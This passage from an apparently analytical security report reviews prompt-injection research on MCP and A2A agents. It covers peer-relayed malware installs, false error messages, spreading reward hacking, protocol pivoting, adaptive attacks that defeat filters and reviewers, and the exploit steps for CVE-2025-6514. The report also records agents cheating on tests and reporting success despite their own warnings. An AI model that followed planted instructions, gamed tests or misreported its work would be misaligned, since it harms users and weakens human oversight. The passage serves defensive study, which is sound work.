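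MCP itself adds a risk through sampling, in which a server asks the host for a completion and can label its own text as coming from the user. Maloyan and Namiot inspected three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and none showed users which prompts came from a server. The attack succeeded 58.3% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.1% on Llama 3.1 70B.

A host can avoid this risk by not offering sampling. Sampling is a client capability in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), although the paper lists it among those a server declares. MCP's maintainers have deprecated sampling, but it will remain in the protocol until at least the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

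Maloyan and Namiot analyze a "v1.0" of the Model Context Protocol specification from December 2024, but the protocol's revisions are identified by date. The launch version dates from November 2024, and three further revisions had come out by the end of 2025. Some of the rules they looked for may have changed before they published.

A repeat of the experiment could settle much of this by recording the exact text that reached the model in each test. If the texts differed, the researchers could test the differences one at a time to see which mattered. No published study appears to have done this with models from 2026.

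### Evidence from other comparisons

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite overall result in an earlier study, *Bridging AI and Software Security*. They ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, using tools for finance and healthcare. The attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with direct function calls and 62.59% of the time with MCP.

Those totals combine two kinds of attack. Some used conventional methods, such as altering the data that passes between the model and its tools. MCP did better against these, which Gasmi and colleagues attribute to its separation of tool execution from the agent. MCP did worse against attacks aimed at the model, including prompt injection, and 68.28% of these succeeded. Maloyan and Namiot's results point in the same direction.

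Gasmi and colleagues suggest that MCP passes more context to the model and keeps sessions open for longer, but they did not vary either feature separately. Results also differed between the two platforms they used for direct function calls. For example, an injection into the system prompt worked on Azure but not on AWS. A comparison between MCP and direct function calls can therefore depend on which platform is used as the baseline.

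The closest test on recent models, by Shaikh and Montaruli in July 2026, shows how much the software around the model can matter when the protocol stays the same. Every setup they tested used MCP, so the test offers no comparison with how the same models would have behaved without it.

Success rates in that test ranged from 4.6% with the AG2 framework to 34.4% with smolagents. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the planted text was meant to trigger, even when the model generated them. smolagents presents tools to the model as Python code with explanatory notes, which Shaikh and Montaruli think increases the model's exposure. Both behaviors are unrelated to MCP's rules.

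Even among the nine setups with similar averages, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 points. Some of this variation could be chance, since each combination had only 45 scenarios. Still, changing only the host software can apparently produce differences as large as the one Maloyan and Namiot attribute to the protocol.

These studies give little reason to think that an instruction becomes more persuasive because it arrives over MCP. The protocol probably adds to the danger indirectly, by making it easy to connect many servers from different suppliers to one agent. Each connection exposes the agent to another party's text and gives an attacker more tools to misuse.

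### Does an agent trust its peers too much?

An agent that refuses a harmful request from a user might accept it from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 18 models by sending agents malicious instructions in three ways to try to get them to install malware on a test machine.

In the first case, a user gave the instructions to the agent directly. In the second, they were hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering a harmless question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document but had no terminal access, so it asked a second agent to run the command.

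Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. This makes the headline rates high and leaves little room for them to differ between routes. Their detailed results allow a finer comparison.

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Combinations of model and prompt that worked |
|---|---|---|
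| Directly from the user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Through a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

On average, commands relayed by a peer still succeed slightly more often than direct requests, but the results differ widely between models. Llama 4 resisted all six prompts when they came from the user but ran the malware for four of them when a peer relayed the command. The number of successful prompts rose from two to five for Claude 4 Opus and fell from six to four for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

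Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peers as inherently trustworthy. Their experiment does not isolate trust, however, because the first agent passed only the command to the second. The original prompts also contained pressure to act immediately, odd spelling and orders to ignore prior knowledge, all of which might make a model more likely to refuse.

The two agents also had different system prompts. The second agent was told in its prompt that other agents would call it to complete specific operations, so running a command from a peer was its job. To isolate the effect of trust, the researchers would have to send the same bare command under the same system prompt and change only the stated sender.

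A smaller test with three models supports this alternative explanation. The agent could use only a tool for checking network connections. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the pressure in the prompt led the model to add the malicious command to the tool's input. The peer attack failed on all three models because the second agent took the network address from the request and ignored the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a general willingness to do whatever a peer asks. The peer attack worked again with a more flexible tool.

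None of this involved A2A, and both agents belonged to the same system. The results therefore apply to delegation in general. For A2A, they suggest that an honest agent that summarizes or relays a request may make it look more innocent by removing the signs that would have made the next agent refuse.

### False errors and honest intermediaries

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied a related way to get past a refusal. They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for teams of agents that specialize in jobs such as reading files or running code. In most setups, a coordinating agent, called the orchestrator, decides which agent acts next.

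The attacker controls only a file or web page. When the file-reading agent opens it, the text looks like an error message saying the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The agent reports this to the orchestrator as the result of its work. The orchestrator, trying to complete the user's request, tells the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

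When the attack came from a web page, it succeeded on average 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Three older styles of prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. Some models were also much more likely to run the malicious code in a web attack than when the user asked for it openly. GPT-4o, for example, never ran it when asked openly but did so in 58% to 90% of the web attacks.

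The two requests differed, as they did in Lupinacci and colleagues' study. In a direct request for malicious code, the purpose is explicit, whereas the false error presents running the code as a step in opening a file. Triedman and colleagues could have measured how much the other agents contributed by showing the false error to a single agent able to both read files and run code, but their baselines do not include this test.

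The logs show that one agent can recognize a danger without the rest of the team acting on its warning. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write malicious code, another wrote it with a comment saying not to run it, and a third ran it.

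Triedman and colleagues present their attack as a new class, separate from prompt injection, because it manipulates the status reports that agents use to coordinate. The distinction helps developers decide which messages to check, but the attack still fits the usual definition of prompt injection because it begins with planted text that a model follows. The near-zero success rates of older attacks show that their wording worked badly on these systems, but not that the new attack exploits a different weakness in the model.

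All the agents were honest, and the experiments used neither MCP nor A2A. The models date from 2024, so the success rates may not hold for current models. The coordination problem is less likely to disappear with better models, because an orchestrator still has to act on reports about work it has not seen.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

An agent may also copy another's behavior when nobody has asked it to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by tailoring its code to the test, which the instructions forbade and Vaid counted as cheating.

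When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

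Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One agent in each network had orders to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, where Vaid controlled what each agent saw, because neighbors may have cheated for a shared reason rather than because they influenced each other.

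The spread of cheating was limited. Warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12% in the networks, and none of the 3,055 agents there cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the comparisons between models, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These experiments involve no attacker. The planted cheater broke a rule about tests but did not try to control the other agents, steal data or send them hidden instructions. The security concern is that a compromised peer could influence other agents just by sharing work that looks successful, which a filter that searches messages for instructions would not detect.

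It is uncertain how far this applies to an attack. Copying the cheat helped each agent with its own task, since legitimate code could not pass the test. Leaking a customer list would not usually help an agent finish its work, so the agent might not copy a peer that did so. An unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a permission check to finish faster, is more similar to the cheat.

### Protocol pivoting

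Attackers who break into one computer on a company's network often use it to reach others, a technique security engineers call lateral movement. Syed applies the idea to agents and calls it protocol pivoting when the attacker crosses from one protocol to another.

Syed describes four steps, illustrated here with a purchasing example. First, a company's assistant reads a supplier's web page that contains a planted instruction. Second, it follows the instruction and uses an MCP tool to look up the company's spending limits. Third, it delegates an order to a purchasing agent over A2A, and that agent accepts the task because it comes from the company's own assistant. Fourth, the purchasing agent negotiates with an outside seller in the company's name and agrees to a bad price.

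Each receiver in this example can verify the previous sender and still carry out the attacker's plan. The purchasing agent has no standard way to trace the chain back to the web page that started it, just as A2A loses the original user's identity.

The draft assumes that the downstream agent "inherits the originating agent's trust", but A2A does not require this. The receiving agent authenticates its caller and can apply its own limits, such as a maximum order value. How far the attacker gets in the third and fourth steps therefore depends largely on the permissions the company has set up.

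Syed reports no measurements of protocol pivoting and leaves it for further analysis. The draft expired on 3 December 2026, which leaves the proposal without a current text. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, so the expiry does not reflect a judgment of the idea. Acharya and Gupta list a similar threat, cross-protocol confusion, and note that none of the three benchmarks they compare covers it.

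In the absence of direct tests, probability gives a rough idea of the risk. Gasmi and colleagues model the success of a chain of attacks as the product of its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

*pᵢ* is the chance that step *i* works if all the earlier steps have worked. If each of four steps works half the time, the whole chain works about 6% of the time. But later steps may be easier than the first, since the request comes from a known agent and may no longer contain suspicious text. If the first step works half the time and the other three work 80% of the time, the chain works about 26% of the time.

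Gasmi and colleagues report that their chained attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, far more often than their attacks did overall. Under their own formula, a chain cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step, so the chains may have consisted of unusually easy steps, or the language model that judged the results may have counted some partial successes as full ones. Neither explanation supports applying these rates to an attack across MCP and A2A.

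Protocol pivoting is probably better understood as a path for prompt injection than as a new class of vulnerability. The attack in the purchasing example can't start without the planted instruction. Its later steps rely on weaknesses that also exist within a single protocol, including broad permissions and requests that don't identify the original user. An attacker could get much the same result through three A2A agents, or through several MCP servers connected to one host.

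Crossing between protocols could still add its own weakness if safety information is lost. For example, the host may mark its session as tainted after the assistant reads the supplier's page, but A2A has no standard field for passing that mark to the purchasing agent, which would then treat the order as routine. Researchers could measure this effect by running the same attack twice, once with all the tools connected to a single host and once with the work split between MCP and A2A.

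## Whether guardrails hold

Developers often respond to reports of these attacks by pointing to a guardrail. The maintainers of MCP's SDK, for example, pointed to the host's review of tool calls. Whether a guardrail holds against a hostile server or peer depends largely on where it gets its information. If it relies on information from the server or peer it is checking, a hostile one can evade it by supplying false information, so the guardrail needs a source that the attacker doesn't control.

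| Guardrail | What it relies on | If the sender lies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for tools marked as risky | The server's label for its own tool | Fails |
| Approval for every call | The host's display of the call and the user's attention | Works if the user notices |
| Instructions in the system prompt | The model's tendency to prefer the developer's text to planted text | Often fails |
| Content filter | The wording of the incoming text | Stops wording it recognizes |
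| Filter on a peer's output | What the peer chooses to send back | Catches bad form but not false content |
| Automated review of the agent's calls | The user's request and the call itself | Works often, but not always |
| Sandbox, network rule or spending limit | Settings that somebody fixed in advance | Works for whatever it covers |

### Tools that label themselves

The four hints in MCP's tool annotations have cautious defaults, which apply when a server leaves a hint out.

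| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite something | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Examine the result for untrusted content |

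A hostile server gains most from a false `readOnlyHint`, which can remove the confirmation dialog. A server that falsely labels a harmless tool destructive only causes an unnecessary warning. A host can therefore safely act on an untrusted server's hint only when the hint makes the host stricter.

Spahr-Summers and Hosmer raised this problem when MCP's designers reviewed the proposal. Under the resulting compromise, each client decides how much weight to give the hints. *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the reference page for MCP's TypeScript SDK, takes a position close to Hosmer's: clients should never base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations.

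The compromise would work if clients judged servers carefully, but most clients treat installation as a sign of trust, according to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post. If a user installs a hostile server, these clients will therefore trust its hints too.

Some widely used hosts rely on tool annotations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT by default asks for confirmation before it calls a tool that can make changes, and it treats any tool without `readOnlyHint` as one. A tool that falsely carries the hint can presumably avoid the confirmation. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and SDKs and found that the code editor VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, also uses the annotations to decide whether to prompt. In 39 of the 41, labeling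 a tool as destructive had no effect.

The maintainers acknowledge that hints don't help a model resist prompt injection, because a fixed label on a tool doesn't change how the model reads a hostile calendar entry. They add that an untrusted server can supply false hints and that hints enforce nothing. They describe a guarantee that a tool can't send data out as "a job for network controls or sandboxing, not a boolean hint". They also note that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has, which a label on one tool can't show.

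Many honest servers leave the hints out. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), Afsar found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), Trofimov and Novikov found at least one hint on 74.0% of 98,291 tools on remote servers, but a single publisher had supplied 45.0% of the tools and annotated every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all tools were marked as destructive. A host that followed the cautious defaults would therefore treat many harmless tools as dangerous and keep interrupting its user.

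### Asking the user

An approval prompt can protect against a server that misdescribes a tool call, because the host can show the user the actual call instead of the server's description. But 32 of the 41 hosts and SDKs that Yao and colleagues examined run ordinary tool calls without a prompt by default.

Servers rarely request confirmation either. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. A server can send the user a question through elicitation, but the host has to relay it, and many hosts don't. Of 168 tools that use elicitation by default before a destructive action, 130 can still run without a human answer when the host can't relay the question. The developers of one server for mapping software turned its confirmation off by default because they expected MCP clients to handle it.

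Some servers accept a confirmation flag that the model itself can set. In a test with low-cost models, Yao and colleagues planted a request to delete a note. Even when the planted text did not mention the flag, the models set it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. The tool's schema named the flag, so a model that had accepted the planted request could easily find it there.

Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairings, neither the tool nor the application enforced a person's approval. They also judged seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, from documentation, and adding these lowers the figure to 47.5%. Both figures are shares of possible pairings, not of the calls people make.

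If every host asked before using any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, the 60.7% would fall to 5.4%. That estimate assumes honest servers, since a hostile server could mark its tools as safe to avoid the prompt. Users would also see many more prompts. Among tools that an automated search flagged as risky but that were not destructive, the share of pairings in which the host asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

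More permission prompts may make each one less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something larger to judge.

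Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting that automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Still, the commands were openly dangerous, and a call that an attacker has made to look routine would probably get past even more people.

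*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files; some reports had both problems. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it silently widens what the user trusts.

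### Instructions and filters

A developer can instead tell the model what to refuse. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, one such sentence in the system prompt cut cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%. An attacker can also keep looking for wording that gets past the instruction.

Tests that use fixed attacks hide this weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get around a model's rules). The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Two of the defenses changed the prompt, one by marking off parts of the text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Standard attacks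 succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Filters that scan text before the model reads it did little better in a similar test. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that adapted attacks succeeded 94% of the time against a filter called PromptGuard, compared with 100% with no defense. The paper proposes a rival filter, but its figures for the two prompt-based defenses closely match those of Nasr and colleagues.

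*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) provides a third comparison, with lower failure rates. Defenses that did well on fixed attacks failed up to 50.0% of the time on adapted ones. The adapted attacks ran on only 40 cases, selected because they were vulnerable, while the fixed attacks ran on 420, so part of the gap may come from the selection. Both models tested were also small.

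These experiments assume a persistent attacker, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave theirs large amounts of computing power. A filter can still stop someone who copies a known attack and moves on. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need much success per attempt. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

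P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 92% for 50 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

A filter on what leaves the system can be much stronger if the developer knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 attacks that changed in response to failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary code that checked the model's answers before they reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, and checking for known secrets is easier than recognizing any confidential fact in any wording. An agent can also send data out through a tool call,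 which a check on its answers to the user would miss.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defenses that still work against attacks adapted to them tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. A filter that judges only wording relies on the property attackers can change most easily.

### Reviewing the call without the explanation

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This is meant to keep an attacker's words from influencing the review.

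Suppose a file tells the agent to send a list of passwords to an outside address for "validation". The agent accepts the instruction and proposes the call. The reviewer has not read the file and sees only the proposed call. It can object because the user never asked the agent to send the passwords, without having to recognize the file as an attack.

In exchange, the reviewer loses some useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a real query or the agent made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

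Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains most of this result, because the average success rate without auto mode's check was only 0.09%. A check made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's automated review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

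Zero successes in 72 scenarios is also consistent with attacks succeeding in about 4% of comparable new scenarios. The attackers had tuned their attempts on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not on the system under test. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such reviewer could catch an agent running a harmful program when the call itself looks routine.

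### Checking a peer's answer

Delegation makes this kind of review harder. When one Claude Code agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorized to the second agent's reviewer. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over. When the second agent finishes, a reviewer examines everything it did, in case a document misled it. If the reviewer finds a problem, it still returns the result but adds a warning.

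That works because both agents run inside one system. A client that delegates over A2A can inspect only what the peer sends back. If it delegates a contract review, it can check the review's form, but not whether the peer read the contract or kept a copy.

Monitoring the peer's machines may not help either. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that an attacker can fully control an agent while the usual measures of system health stay normal. They recommend linking records of messages and tool calls to records of what the machine did, so that an investigator can trace an action to its cause. But another company is unlikely to share such records with every client.

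### The lethal trifecta

Most of these checks examine one tool, message or call at a time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because the attacker can write instructions telling it what to take and where to send it.

The maintainers' post on annotations cites a demonstration that combined a calendar server with a tool for running code on the user's machine. The description of a calendar event contained the attacker's text, and the code tool could both read private files and send them out. A reviewer who examined only the calendar server would have found nothing wrong with it. Similarly, whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can do. The risk comes from the combination of tools and text the agent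 uses in a session.

MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble because users can add servers from different suppliers one by one. A remote server from an unknown supplier brings two of the three ingredients, because its results are untrusted content and the supplier receives whatever the model writes into a call's arguments. Connecting the server to an agent that can read private files adds the third, even if the server only reports the weather.

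A host could track the combination if it knew what each tool does. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by the developer Tim Kellogg, who labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can do something critical. The agent avoids mixing the two. The scheme covers more than the trifecta, since an attacker can do damage without stealing data, such as by deleting files or buying shares. Kellogg labeled about 200 tools himself with the help of a language model, so the labels did not depend on the servers' honesty.

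Several proposals would add similar labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In April 2026, its *Tool Annotations Charter* counted six proposals to change annotations, including one on trust and sensitivity from developers at GitHub and OpenAI. If servers fill in the new labels, a hostile server can falsify those too.

Approving each call separately, like labeling each tool, can miss harm that comes from combining calls. It may be fine for an agent to read a customer list or send a message, but not to send the list in a message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a new request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

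### Limits fixed in advance

The most reliable way to break the trifecta is to remove one of its three elements with ordinary code. Willison thinks the easiest to remove is usually the ability to send data out, because an agent that can't read private data or outside content is much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by restricting outgoing network requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but the restriction applies even if the model follows them.

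The same holds for a sandbox that exposes only one folder or a purchasing system that rejects orders above a set amount. A hostile peer could persuade an agent to order more, but the purchasing system would still reject the order. Budzyn and colleagues suggest budget limits on workflows, which would stop agents from passing work around in circles but could also interrupt long, legitimate jobs.

Such limits fail when the attacker can influence the settings. Claude's tool for fetching web pages was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker could not get Claude to send out data by writing it into a new address. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found that the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. The rule was ordinary code, but an attacker's page could add to the list of permitted addresses,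 and Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed this exception.

A limit can also allow too much. By default, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved domains. These included Anthropic's own, but the rule did not check whose account there received the data. The security company PromptArmor showed that a user's files could therefore be sent to an attacker's Anthropic account.

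Tighter limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. Some tools also need the same access an attacker wants. A network rule would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because an email server has to send email, and the hidden copies left by the same route as the genuine messages.

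## Comparison with code-execution vulnerabilities

A code-execution vulnerability is a defect that lets an attacker run arbitrary commands on someone else's machine. Security engineers treat such defects as emergencies. Most of the attacks described so far end in a tool call that the user did not want, which looks milder, though how much milder depends on the agent's tools. The two kinds of compromise also differ in how an attacker starts them, what evidence they leave and who can stop them.

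| | Code-execution vulnerability | Agent misled by planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Input that a program runs as code, often by handing it to a command shell | Text that a model reads and follows |
| Reliability | Usually works every time on an affected version | Varies with the model, the wording and the attempt |
| Rights gained | Whatever the program's account may do on the machine | Whatever the agent's tools may do |
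| Traces | Unusual processes, such as a shell started by a web service | Ordinary tool calls with valid credentials |
| Who can fix it | The program's developer, with a patch | No single party, though the operator can narrow permissions and the model's developer can lower the success rate |
| Does a CVE fit? | Yes | Only where a particular product should have prevented the harm |

A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its number lets developers, customers and scanning software refer to the same defect.

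### A login address that reached the shell

CVE-2025-6514 is an ordinary code-execution vulnerability in mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts built for local tool servers use remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how a hostile server could exploit it.

The user adds the server's address to the host's settings. When mcp-remote connects, the server responds that a login is required, and mcp-remote requests the login page's address. The server returns a JSON document whose `authorization_endpoint` field should contain a web address. mcp-remote then passed this address to a library that opens pages in the user's browser. On Windows, the library did so by building a command for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. PowerShell can run commands embedded in text, so a server could hide a command in the login address and run it on the user's machine.

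At first, JFrog could only start programs without arguments, because mcp-remote's code either rejected addresses with spaces or replaced the spaces. JFrog then found an unusual form of address that kept the spaces, which gave it full control of the command. On macOS and Linux, the library doesn't use a shell, so an attacker could start programs but had little control over their arguments.

The language model plays no part in this attack. The command runs while mcp-remote is still logging in, before the model has read any tool descriptions from the server, so neither a more careful model nor an approval prompt for tool calls would have prevented it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 have the defect. Glen Maddern, the main maintainer, fixed it in 0.1.16, so users could remedy it by updating.

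An attacker has to run or take over a server that the user connects to, or intercept an unencrypted connection on the local network. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) lists a severity of 9.6 out of 10 for an attack that works over a network, is not complex and requires no account, but depends on some action by the user.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* prohibits both mistakes. Clients MUST reject login addresses that are not web addresses and MUST NOT use a shell to open a login address. The ban on shells is probably the more important rule, since JFrog also launched a program with an address that began with "http".

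### What a misled agent can reach

Suppose an agent has one tool that reads a calendar and another that books meeting rooms. A planted instruction might get it to disclose someone's appointments or book every room. It can't get the agent to install a program or copy a private key, because neither tool can do either. An attacker who runs commands through a defect in the host could do both, if the host's account has the necessary rights.

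More generally, let *A*(*t*) be everything that tool *t* can do with its credentials. The reach of a misled agent with *n* tools is at most

R = A(t₁) ∪ A(t₂) ∪ … ∪ A(tₙ)

where the attacker may use the tools in any order and feed the output of one into another. If one of the tools runs commands, its share of *R* includes everything the operating system allows that tool's account to do. The difference in rights between the two kinds of compromise then disappears, apart from any sandbox around the tool. Coding agents usually have such a tool because they need it to test their work.

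An agent that can only write files may still be able to get a command executed, because many programs read files that tell them what to run. Hirschberg (2026) gives several examples from software development in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, will run a suitably named program from its plugin folder the next time the user calls that plugin. VS Code can run a task automatically when someone opens a folder. Assessing what an agent can do therefore requires knowing which other programs act on the files it can write.

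A planted instruction can sometimes do more damage than code execution. In a container with no credentials and no route to other machines, an attacker with a command shell may find little to steal. But an agent in the same container might have a mail tool that acts for the whole company through a separate service, and a planted instruction could cause the agent to misuse it.

### Reliability and traces

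The mcp-remote attack works on an affected Windows machine whenever the program opens the malicious address. Some other code-execution attacks depend on timing and fail more often, but ordinary programs are far more predictable than models. In the experiments described earlier, planted text succeeded in anywhere from under 1% to nearly all attempts. Attackers can make up for a low success rate with volume, since one public web page may reach thousands of agents with no extra work.

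Code execution often leaves evidence in the operating system. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-30623*, which describes a defect in the model gateway LiteLLM, recommends looking for unexpected processes that LiteLLM starts, particularly shells. Hirschberg likewise advises companies to monitor which programs start other programs, since one that reads a settings file and then launches a shell deserves attention. His company, ARMO, has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring.

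When planted text misleads an agent, the log may show only an authorized agent making a valid call. To find the cause, an investigator also needs the text the model had read before the call, which the host may not have kept. Syed recommends that tool servers write structured logs that attribute each call to an agent, but such logs can't show what prompted the call.

Attribution is harder still when a tool server breaks MCP's rules by forwarding a client's access token to another service, because that service may log the request under the wrong identity. Process monitoring is also less useful with coding agents because they routinely start shells.

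### Request forgery through tool parameters

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a tool that fetches web addresses to send a request to a machine inside a company's network. One common target is a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which programs on a rented machine can obtain credentials.

Someone without access to the tool server can carry out this attack through an agent. The attacker publishes a page containing instructions for the model to fetch the metadata address. If the model follows them, the server makes the request and returns the credentials as a tool result. The page can also contain instructions to include the credentials in a later call to an outside address.

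This attack combines prompt injection with an implementation defect. Instructions injected through a page lead the model to request an internal address, and the server fails to refuse the request. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists these as separate threats, the first a failure to distinguish input from instructions and the second a failure to validate input. Fixing the server is the more dependable remedy because a correct check blocks the address regardless of what the page contains.

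Requiring a login does little to stop the attack, since the agent already has one. For an ordinary web service, a flaw that only authenticated callers can exploit is less serious than one that anyone can exploit. But if an authenticated caller is an agent that reads public web pages, an outsider may be able to exploit the flaw through that agent.

Syed points to public reports of this defect in two well-known servers: a web-fetching server in the MCP project's own collection and Microsoft's server for controlling a browser. The browser server may use the user's own browser profile, so a forged request could also reach sites where the user is logged in.

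The reports show that the defect occurs in real software, but not how common it is. Syed's scanner, mcp-safeguard, sends a server requests for a harmless page, a page that redirects to a forbidden address, and the metadata address itself. So far, Syed has tested it only on servers built to contain the defect. MCPTox, which Syed cites as evidence that such weaknesses are exploitable in practice, measured whether models obey poisoned tool descriptions, so it provides little evidence about how servers check addresses.

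A hostile tool server can also use request forgery against the client. During login, the client fetches several addresses that the server supplies, any of which could point into the client's own network. Like the mcp-remote attack, this one does not require a model. *Security Best Practices* recommends similar address checks for clients.

### OX Security's case against the SDKs

To use a local tool server, a host first has to start it. The host's settings name a program and its arguments, as in this shortened example:

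```json
{
  "command": "python",
  "args": ["weather_server.py"]
}
```

The MCP SDK starts the program and exchanges messages with it over STDIO. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this arrangement a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. OX's argument has four premises:

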